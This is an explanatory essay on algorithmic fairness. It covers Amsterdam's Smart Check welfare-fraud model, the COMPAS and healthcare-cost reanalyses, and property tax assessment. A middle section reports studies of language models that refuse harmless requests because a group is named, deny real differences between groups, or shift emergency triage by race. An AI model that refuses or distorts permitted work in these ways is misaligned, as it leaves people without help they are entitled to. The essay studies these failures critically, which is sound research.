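Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. Caseworkers decided which applications to investigate, and the city built a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening. An investigation can be stressful even for applicants who are then approved, because investigators may request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

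The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the code and documents and had the city run further tests on its confidential data.

Smart Check used 15 inputs covering applicants' addresses, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. None stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background, but the developers knew that some could be stand-ins for such characteristics. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what produced a score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

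The training labels came from past investigations and recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some groups, the model could learn the same bias.

### Four criteria, two verdicts

The city's fairness criterion was the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. For a group with base rate p, this equals

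false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The city chose this criterion to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports compared it with three other criteria on the original model, before any bias mitigation. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
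| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four published criteria. It flagged a larger share of them overall, a larger share of them by mistake, and a larger share of those who had done nothing wrong. The fourth criterion was the share of flagged applicants who had been flagged by mistake. That share was higher for Dutch applicants, so by this criterion the model was biased against them.

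Equal false positive shares would not have protected innocent Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were innocent according to the labels. Equalizing the shares leaves innocent members of a group at higher risk of being wrongly flagged when the labels give that group a higher base rate, which matters even more if the labels are biased.

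### What reweighting changed

Before the pilot, the city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators reviewed the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own decisions showed a different bias, as women were more likely than men to face a needless investigation.

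The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for the other applications. After retraining, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal.

As a side effect, reweighting substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents, whose rate was already higher, and other applicants. Because nationality wasn't an input, reweighting could work only by changing how the model used other information, which may be why it also affected parents.

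When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out meeting certain fairness criteria exactly at the same time, but a model that violates several of them can still get closer to meeting all of them. The theorems therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that such side effects are mathematically guaranteed in that case, or its conclusion that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another.

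Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. If the city had randomly dropped one in five of the original model's flags against non-Dutch applicants, the gap in the share flagged would have fallen from 18.5 percentage points to 7.9, the gap in false positive rates from 18.0 to 9.2, and the gap in false positive shares from 4.0 to 0.4. The share of flags against non-Dutch applicants that were wrong would have stayed at 33.3%, and the gap in that share would not have changed, because random removal drops correct and incorrect flags in proportion.

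This would be levelling down, because the city would also miss more non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, about 7 for every 100 applicants. Better predictions can avoid this. A perfect model would wrongly flag no one in either group, and the gap in the share flagged would shrink to the 12.7-point difference in base rates.

### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The bias was now in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men.

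The model also failed at its main task. Investigations increased, but they were about as likely to find a real problem as they had been under the caseworkers. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the system.

Reweighting alone can't explain the reversal, because on the earlier data the reweighted model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. Something else must have changed when the same model was used in the pilot, such as the mix of applicants or the way investigators judged them. Chance may also have played a part, because the pilot lasted only a few months.

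Reweighting could still have contributed. How much it shifts scores depends on the difference in base rates between groups in the training data. If that difference was smaller among the new applicants, the correction would have been too strong and could have reversed the bias.

A simpler explanation for the rise in investigations is that more than half the applications in the training data were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the population receiving benefits. Suppose 7% was also the true rate among new applicants, and the inputs were as informative for them as for the training applications. A model trained on data with a base rate of 50% would then give a score of 0.56 to someone whose real risk was only about 9%. To flag only people with a real risk above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

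This is the same error that affected the cancer models trained on rebalanced data, and it would have occurred without any bias mitigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. But a higher threshold might not have removed the new bias against women and Dutch applicants.

The pilot's design made the results harder to interpret. Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no manual decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The city could instead have let caseworkers keep screening while the model scored the same applications in the background. Investigators could then have reviewed everyone flagged by either method, plus a random sample of the rest to find cases both had missed.

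## Do language models trained against bias become over-cautious?

An over-cautious numerical model flags too many people. A language model can also decline to answer, or give a cautious answer that is wrong. Training chatbots to avoid prejudiced and harmful text can lead to three kinds of failure. The model may refuse a harmless request because it mentions a group. It may answer but deny a real or legally recognised difference between groups. Or it may change a decision in one group's favour when only the group's name has changed.

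Experiments show that general harmlessness training can cause needless refusals, and that instructions to avoid bias can cause or worsen the other two failures. None of the studies below isolates the effect of training against bias in a current model.

### How ratings teach a model to react to words

After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through preference training. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss for each pair is

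−ln σ(β × [gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer]).

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when preference training began. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference between two answers' gains into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for preferring an answer. If raters prefer refusals mostly on prompts that contain certain words, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever those words appear.

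*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examines Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. About 27% of the data is the harmlessness part, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then compared the answers they got. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in this part, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness part. Suppose a group's name appears in 5% of harmlessness prompts and 0.5% of helpfulness prompts. Then 79% of the prompts containing the name would come from the harmlessness part, and the name alone would be a useful predictor of a harmful request.

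Most of the preferred answers were also poor examples of caution. In a sample of about 4,200 from the harmlessness part, only 11.8% properly declined or explained the harm. 44.5% were useless, for instance because the model hadn't understood the question, and 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

To measure the effect, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They tested the models on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows how often each model refused a safe prompt.

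| Starting model | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Full dataset without prompts containing identity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Each row starts from the same model, so adding the harmlessness data caused the jump in refusals. But those data cover theft, drugs and privacy as well as racist language, so this is evidence about safety training in general. The last column comes closer to isolating the effect of identity words. Removing prompts with any of 50 such words reduced needless refusals in two of the three models, but it also made all three refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so the models may have become less inclined to refuse anything. Removing the same number of prompts at random would have helped separate the two explanations.

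A second test swapped the group named in otherwise identical safe prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of prompts that named African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older". The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some confused answers as refusals. Confusion alone wouldn't explain why the rate depended so much on the group.

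### Refusals in newer models

Newer models refuse harmless requests much less often, although the rate depends on the test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models. Two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, also judged whether each answer was a refusal, and their judgments gave closely matching refusal rates. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused by some of the Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024.

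| | BOLD | XSTest | ToxiGen | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 9.8% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 4.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.01% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The larger models almost never refused prompts from BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different races, genders, professions and beliefs. Refusals were more common on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. The prompts that Llama 3 8B refused included a statement by someone proud to be Jewish.

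Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behavior is stable within a family of models and that it probably comes from the training that comes after a model learns to predict text. The BOLD results fit the first claim poorly, since refusals by Llama models of similar size fell from 8.9% to 0.5% over three versions. The second claim is plausible, but the audit found only a correlation, because it compared finished models that differ in many ways.

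Some newer commercial models still refuse prompts because of a group's name. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences in English and the same sentences in Swahili. The sentences combined 50 neutral templates, such as "A … is known for", with descriptions of people. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

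Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this seems to be a mistake, because with 50 templates any rate would be a multiple of 2%. If 17.8% is instead the share of all refusals, it matches 30 of the 169, which would mean GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a Black person, or 60%.

The difference between languages suggests that English words triggered the refusals, since the content was meant to be the same. It isn't proof, because the text was machine-translated and native speakers found errors in the Swahili. Many of the templates also invite a generalisation about a group, so a developer could defend declining some of them, though declining them only in English would be harder to defend.

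### Why bias tests miss refusals

Researchers often delete refusals before they measure bias because a refusal contains little text to score, but this also removes the evidence that a model refuses prompts about some groups more than others. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness, and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 8B refused 20 of 60 prompts about Americans and 43 of 60 about North Koreans, while the other two models refused none.

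Including refusals in the score doesn't solve the problem if they count as unbiased. Suppose 20% of a model's answers about each group are biased. With the refusal rates above, biased answers make up 13.3% of all responses about Americans but only 5.7% of those about North Koreans, so the model appears to treat North Koreans better even though it answers fewer questions about them.

Kashif and colleagues found this pattern when they added the refusals back to the responses scored by seven tools. On one tool that counts biased words, answers about North Koreans had scored 2.16 times as high as answers about Americans, and the refusals lowered that ratio to 1.95. With Llama as the judge, the ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03. The gap grew on a third tool, but only because its list of hurtful words included "can", which it matched in "I can't". They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately,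 because a tool that scores one response at a time can't detect a difference between groups.

The same problem affects the comparison between English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 completed 39.2% of the English prompts about race and ethnicity with a stereotype, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. The published statistics imply 600 prompts in each language. If the judge counted the 104 English refusals as free of stereotypes, then GPT-5.2 gave a stereotype in about 47% of the English prompts it answered, and refusals account for most of the 12-point gap.

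### Denying real differences

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for models that answer questions but wrongly treat groups as the same. It has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets cover facts about religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four require value judgements, such as which assumption about a person would be more harmful. None of the sets covers medical differences.

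One legal question is about which headpiece a shop may refuse to allow at an interview if it forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, and a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

The test uses two measures. Difference awareness is the share of difference questions that the model answers correctly, much like a true positive rate. Contextual awareness resembles positive predictive value and equals

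A / (A + W),

where A is the number of difference questions answered correctly and W is the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero, while random guessing gives one third on both measures.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older bias tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Older tests can miss the problem because most of them (32 of the 37 the researchers reviewed) reward treating groups identically. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

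The researchers then added instructions against bias to the prompts of three larger models, which lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model might correctly say that women are overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, say that neither sex is. Because the models were already trained, this shows an effect of the instructions, not of training. One instruction said that the law forbade the model to consider any protected characteristic, so a wrong answer could have come from following the instruction.

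In October 2026, a retest by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the four sets of value questions to ten models and found that the problem persists. The table shows the difference awareness of GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model tested.

| | Asked directly | Asked to reconsider | Asked in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
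| Offensive statements | 27.1% | 12.0% | 43.6% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 24.8% | 89.7% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 11.6% | 55.8% |

The middle column averages three follow-up prompts. Two included an instruction to avoid bias and one only repeated the question, so that instruction may not explain the whole decline. Across all ten models, reconsidering lowered the score in 33 of 40 cases.

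In the two-step version, the model first judged whether group membership mattered and then answered. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* treats the improvement as evidence that models can recognise differences but default to equal treatment. However, the two steps also led GPT-5.6 Luna to treat group membership as relevant when it wasn't. On affirmative action, it judged group membership relevant in 96.7% of cases, when the correct share was half. The published scores imply that its accuracy on equal-treatment questions fell from 44% to 14%.

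People can reasonably dispute the answer key for the value questions. For example, the key's answers on affirmative action are correct only if an underrepresented group should get extra help. A low score on these questions therefore doesn't always mean that a model got a fact wrong.

### Before and after alignment

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before alignment, the model endorsed 49.6% of statements linking "black" with weapons, guilt or negative traits. Afterward, it endorsed 8.1%. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with good or bad words, alignment increased how often it gave "black" the bad one, from 64.1% to 91.4% of the time (an even split would be 50%).

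The researchers found that alignment made the words "black" and "white" register more as colours than as races inside a smaller Llama 3 model. They suggest that this kept the model's safeguards against racial bias from activating. When they altered the model's internal activity so that the words registered as races, its biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Another reading is that, when the words register as colours, the model repeats the old association of black with bad things, which isn't clearly a judgement about Black people. With names typical of Black and white Americans, the aligned 70B model paired the Black name with the bad word 38.5% of the time, a slight lean against the stereotype.

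The two versions of the model share the same original training, so the comparison is evidence that alignment changed the model's behaviour. But alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid many harms besides bias, and Sun and colleagues did not separately test the part aimed at bias.

### Training a model to recognise differences

More training can reduce the problem. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,800 questions from Wang and Phan's eight sets, but changed the task so that the model only had to say whether a correct answer depends on a difference between groups. The researchers gave a stronger model the right label for each question and had it write a short explanation. They then trained Llama 3 8B to produce those explanations and labels.

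The full DART method raised accuracy on 1,624 test questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. Part of this gain came from better formatting, since 26.8% of the original model's outputs contained no usable answer and counted as wrong. The rest came almost entirely from questions where groups should be treated alike, on which accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. On questions where a difference mattered, it fell slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%. The original model's main error on this task was treating groups differently when it should have treated them alike, although Pan and colleagues present DART as a remedy for models that ignore differences.

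The first round of training also made some explanations more harmful. For example, a model might correctly say that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but add that Catholics have better moral understanding. Pan and colleagues compared each explanation with the original model's and found that 435, or 26.8% of the test set, had become more harmful. They then had the stronger model write safer versions and trained on those as well, which reduced the number to 119.

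The repair changed accuracy little, from 68.2% to 68.8%. Training the 8B model took about four hours on one high-end graphics processor, plus the time to generate and check explanations. An optional safeguard has the model answer twice, which doubles the computation needed to run it.

The larger problem is that the researchers trained the model on corrected versions of the 435 faulty explanations from the test questions, then tested it on the same questions. The drop to 119 therefore shows that the model learned those corrections, but not how well it would avoid similar faults elsewhere. In outside safety tests, the repaired model never declined to answer, even when the prompt contained hateful text. A hate-speech detector scored its output as worse on two of the four tests, which Pan and colleagues attribute mostly to detector errors.

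They also tested the model on 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, public policy and education. Refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%, and the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%. The 34.3% isn't a refusal rate for harmless medical questions, because it covers all four fields and some questions contained harmful premises. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may refuse less.

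### Race and emergency triage

A model can overcorrect in a medical decision without refusing to answer. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five language models on versions of 120 real emergency cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. The models assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency.

Swapping "White" and "Black" changed the urgency level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Across all five models, the Black version got the more urgent level in 462 of these cases and the White version in 112. The models' answers vary somewhat between runs, which would produce changes in both directions. The difference between the two counts, about 5% of all comparisons, is a net shift towards more urgent care for the Black version.

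These models are meant to work in teams, so the researchers also had five copies of each model discuss a case and agree on an urgency level. They tried four ways of organising the discussion, and the average gap favoured the Black version in all 20 combinations of model and format. Telling the team to be fair in its final step, or removing words about race from that step, barely changed the gap. By then, race had already influenced the levels the copies proposed.

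Asking every copy to recognise and correct its own bias widened the racial gap in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the average gap grew from 0.044 to 0.071 of an urgency level. Like the difference awareness results, this is evidence that instructing a trained model to avoid bias can make it treat people less equally. Removing race from the case before giving it to any copy eliminated the gap and barely changed accuracy.

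It is less clear whether the more urgent levels were too urgent. The researchers could compare the models' ratings with the hospital's recorded level for 60 cases. Every model exceeded the hospital's level more often for the Black version than for the White version, with counts ranging from 7 against 0 to 14 against 2. By the hospital's standard, this is over-triage, which can take staff away from sicker patients. But some models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so the shift also corrected some errors. In four of the five models, the average error was slightly smaller for the Black version.

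*Disparity Laundering* did not test why the models favoured the Black version. Training against bias could be the reason, but so could general safety training, or medical writing in the original training text about the undertreatment of Black patients. Researchers could test the first explanation by training two copies of the same base model, one without the examples about bias, and giving both the same emergency cases.

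## When can a model become both fairer and more accurate?

To make a model both fairer and more accurate, developers have to change the data, the labels, the class of models or the measure of error, because a fairness constraint can't raise measured accuracy while all four stay the same. They can predict an outcome closer to the one people care about, collect better data on the group the model serves worst, or correct a model that is too simple. Choosing the fairest of several models with nearly equal accuracy avoids most of the loss in accuracy but doesn't by itself improve predictions.

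### Predicting illness instead of cost

The best-known example of a better label comes from a commercial tool that used healthcare cost as a stand-in for need when picking patients for an extra-care programme. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with their later costs and illnesses.

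The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

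The researchers then trained three models on the same features but with different labels. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency care | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

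Changing the label made the model better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The programme was for ill patients, so the model became more accurate at its intended task.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past records, so it doesn't show how many patients later got better care. In October 2019, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the tool, to correct the bias or stop using it.

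Recorded diagnoses can also understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked laboratory results and blood pressure, and these too showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. This second measure of health makes their case much stronger than if they had only argued that cost must be biased.

### The COMPAS reanalysis

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) makes a similar argument about COMPAS, the reoffending score at the centre of the 2016 dispute. It argues that courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but the available data record who gets arrested, often for something minor. If police arrest Black people more readily, a fairness constraint that lowers accuracy on arrests could raise accuracy on actual crime.

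Using a version of the constrained training described earlier, they produced a series of models that came progressively closer to demographic parity. Between the first model and the one nearest parity, accuracy fell 23.5 percentage points for Black people, from 76.0% to 52.5%, and 3.7 points for everyone else, from 81.9% to 78.2%. The article reports these losses as 30.93% and 4.51% of the starting accuracy.

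The researchers then compared the models' ratings with rearrests within two years. They repeated the experiment with equalised odds as the constraint. The table gives all the counts, with "flagged" meaning rated high risk.

| | Black: before | Black: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity** | | | | |
| Rearrest, flagged | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Rearrest, not flagged (missed) | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
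| No rearrest, flagged (false alarm) | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| No rearrest, not flagged | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |
| **Equalised odds** | | | | |
| Rearrest, flagged | 200 | 129 | 90 | 51 |
| Rearrest, not flagged (missed) | 62 | 133 | 89 | 128 |
| No rearrest, flagged (false alarm) | 96 | 27 | 45 | 12 |
| No rearrest, not flagged | 263 | 332 | 399 | 432 |

This table reverses the labels in the article's own tables, where "positive" means a low-risk rating, although an earlier passage in the article defines it as high risk. The counts fit only the low-risk definition. If "positive" meant rearrest, 58% of Black people and 71% of others in the test would have been rearrested, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found rearrest rates of 43% for Black and 30% for white defendants in the same follow-up data.

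Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use "false negatives" to mean people wrongly rated high risk. They report that these errors fell from 63 to 2 among Black people, which happened because the model almost stopped flagging anyone. False negatives in the usual sense fall when a model flags more people. Before the constraint, the model flagged 35% of Black people and 13% of others. Afterwards it flagged 2% and 1%, and it missed 95% of later rearrests in both groups. Flagging so few people brought it close to demographic parity. Its overall accuracy on rearrest was 65.9%, compared with 64.5% for a model that flags nobody.

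The headline accuracy loss of 30.93% is probably a drop in agreement with COMPAS, not in accuracy on rearrest. For its classification tasks, the article divided COMPAS's own scores into high and low. The reported figures also don't match the counts above, which show accuracy on rearrest falling from 72.6% to 59.4% for Black people and from 75.8% to 72.4% for others. A model can disagree with COMPAS more often without being worse at predicting crime.

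The article describes the first model in each of its two series as the ordinary one that maximises accuracy, but these two models differ. On the same 621 Black people, one flagged 218 and the other 296, and the second predicted rearrest more accurately. At least one of them is therefore not the most accurate unconstrained model, so the losses measured from it are unreliable.

The separate tables for Hispanic people are also faulty, because they list 731 of the 1,244 people in the test (59%) as Hispanic. In Barenstein's version of the data, only about 15% of defendants are neither Black nor white, so these tables probably combine Black and Hispanic people.

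### Does ordinary training amplify bias?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that prediction models make the bias in their data worse. In the COMPAS data, non-Black people received high scores at 48% of the rate for Black people. In the predictions of a logistic regression trained on those data, the figure was 38%. They attribute the drop to training on a biased outcome.

But amplification also happens when every label is correct. In the hospital example, the illness rate in group B is 57% of the rate in group A, while the model flags people in B at 40% of the rate in A. The gap widens because a threshold turns moderately different risks into yes-or-no decisions. Amplification is a good reason to examine the threshold, but it isn't evidence that the labels are biased.

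They also estimate that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19% compared with otherwise similar people. The variables they list include age, sex and custody status but no count of earlier arrests, so criminal record may explain part of this difference. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* adjusted for earlier crimes, later rearrest, age and sex, and still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

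### The limit of the label argument

The follow-up data can't show that the constrained model is better at predicting crime, because they share the bias that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to. In most of its analysis, ProPublica defined reoffending as "a new arrest within two years". If police arrest Black people too readily, the resulting errors appear both in these data and in the data used to train a score.

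Barenstein had already found a different error in the same records. Among people it had observed for less than two years, ProPublica kept those who were rearrested and dropped those who weren't. This added 998 people and raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The 51% and 39% that Chouldechova used came from the uncorrected data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the corrected version, but correcting the follow-up period doesn't remove any bias in who gets arrested.

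A simple equation shows why the records can't settle the matter. Suppose that police never arrest an innocent person but miss some offenders. Then in each group

recorded rearrest rate = true reoffending rate × share of reoffenders caught.

In the test data, the recorded reoffending rates are 42% for Black people and 29% for others. Both groups might actually reoffend at 50%, with police catching 84% of Black reoffenders and 57% of others. Or police might catch 70% of reoffenders in each group, with true rates of 60% and 41%. The records fit both cases equally well. Giving both groups equal risk ratings would be about right in the first case and wrong in the second. A model that rates 98% of people low risk would be badly wrong in both.

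The answer changes if many arrests are of innocent people. Under the demographic parity constraint, the model stopped flagging 143 Black people who were rearrested and 61 who were not. If none of the 61 had committed a new crime, at least 41 of the 143 (29%) would have to be innocent for this change not to reduce the model's accuracy in predicting actual crime. The required share would be higher if some of the 61 had committed crimes without getting caught.

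Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give good reasons to distrust arrest data, especially for drugs. They cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and say that it doesn't reduce safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests. That condition is sensible, but they don't show that either of their models meets it.

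Developers could check some of the mismatch more easily by comparing the models' ratings with arrests for violent crime alone. These are closer to what courts want to predict, although they still record arrests rather than offenses. Victim surveys or confidential surveys of offending could provide a second measure, much as blood tests did for Obermeyer and colleagues. Without a second measure, any claim that real accuracy has risen rests on an untested assumption about the label.

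Mortgage lending has a similar gap between the label and the outcome. In an earlier study that the article describes, Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on lenders' past decisions to approve or reject applications. Constrained training narrowed the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5, and approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants, while the false positive rate rose by 362%. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model approved but a lender had rejected. Nobody knows whether these applicants would have repaid, so the accuracy and false positive figures measure only how far the model departs from past lending decisions.

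### Better data on the worst-served group

More records can help when a group is so small that a model can't estimate its risk well. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain symptom in a minority group are sick, and a hospital wants to flag anyone whose risk is above 50%. If the hospital has only 20 past cases from this group, there is about a one-in-eight chance that fewer than half of them were sick. The model would then flag nobody in the group with the symptom and be wrong about 60% of them instead of 40%. With 200 past cases, this mistake would almost never happen. To find the sick people among group B's low scorers, though, the hospital would need a new feature, such as the blood test described earlier, rather than more records.

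The largest test of adding features concerns American property taxes. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. In 98% of these counties, assessments were regressive, meaning that cheaper homes were assessed at a higher share of their sale price.

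Missing information can lead an assessor to overtax cheaper houses without any intent to favour the rich. Suppose two houses would sell for $100,000 and $300,000. An assessor who can't tell them apart values both at $200,000, so the first owner pays twice the proper tax and the second pays two-thirds of it. If the assessor learns the houses' sizes and changes the values to $140,000 and $260,000, each error shrinks from $100,000 to $40,000. The tax is also fairer, because the first owner now pays 1.4 times the proper amount and the second pays 0.87 times.

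Smith and colleagues built pairs of assessment models to see how often this happens. In one experiment, the first model used three features of a home, such as its size and age, and the second used all available features. In another, they started from existing assessments and added public census data on neighbourhoods, such as income and education but not race.

| | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
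|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The success rates of 99.9% and 96.2% apply only to counties where both measures changed significantly. With census data, about one county in seven met that condition. The result is strong evidence that conflicts are rare in this setting, but it doesn't mean census data would noticeably improve most counties' assessments.

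Four features of the task explain why fairness and accuracy improved together. The researchers added information instead of imposing a constraint, so the new models could do things the old ones couldn't. Existing methods were weak; in a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Sale prices also provided a direct check on the predictions. Most importantly, the fairness measure compares each assessment with the home's own price, so a perfect model is perfectly fair. This isn't true of demographic parity when base rates differ between groups.

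Even so, accuracy and fairness don't have to rise together. One measure of fairness in the study is the slope of log(assessed value / sale price) against log(sale price), where zero means a proportional tax and a negative slope means a regressive one. If models 1 and 2 have the same average prediction on the log scale, then moving from 1 to 2 makes the tax fairer when

(variance of predictions 2 − variance of predictions 1) > (mean squared error 2 − mean squared error 1).

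A more accurate model fails this test if the variance of its predictions falls by more than its error does. New information usually spreads predictions out, as it did for the two houses.

Property tax appeals can make home assessments more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct assessments that were too high, but mostly for expensive homes, leaving similar errors on cheap homes uncorrected.

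Sale prices are not a neutral label either. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for up to 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that matching assessments to these prices would still make taxes fairer, because owners in these neighbourhoods would stop paying tax on value they couldn't get from a buyer. In their models, census data lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. These are neighbourhood averages, so they don't show what would happen to individual Black owners.

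### Correcting a model that is too simple

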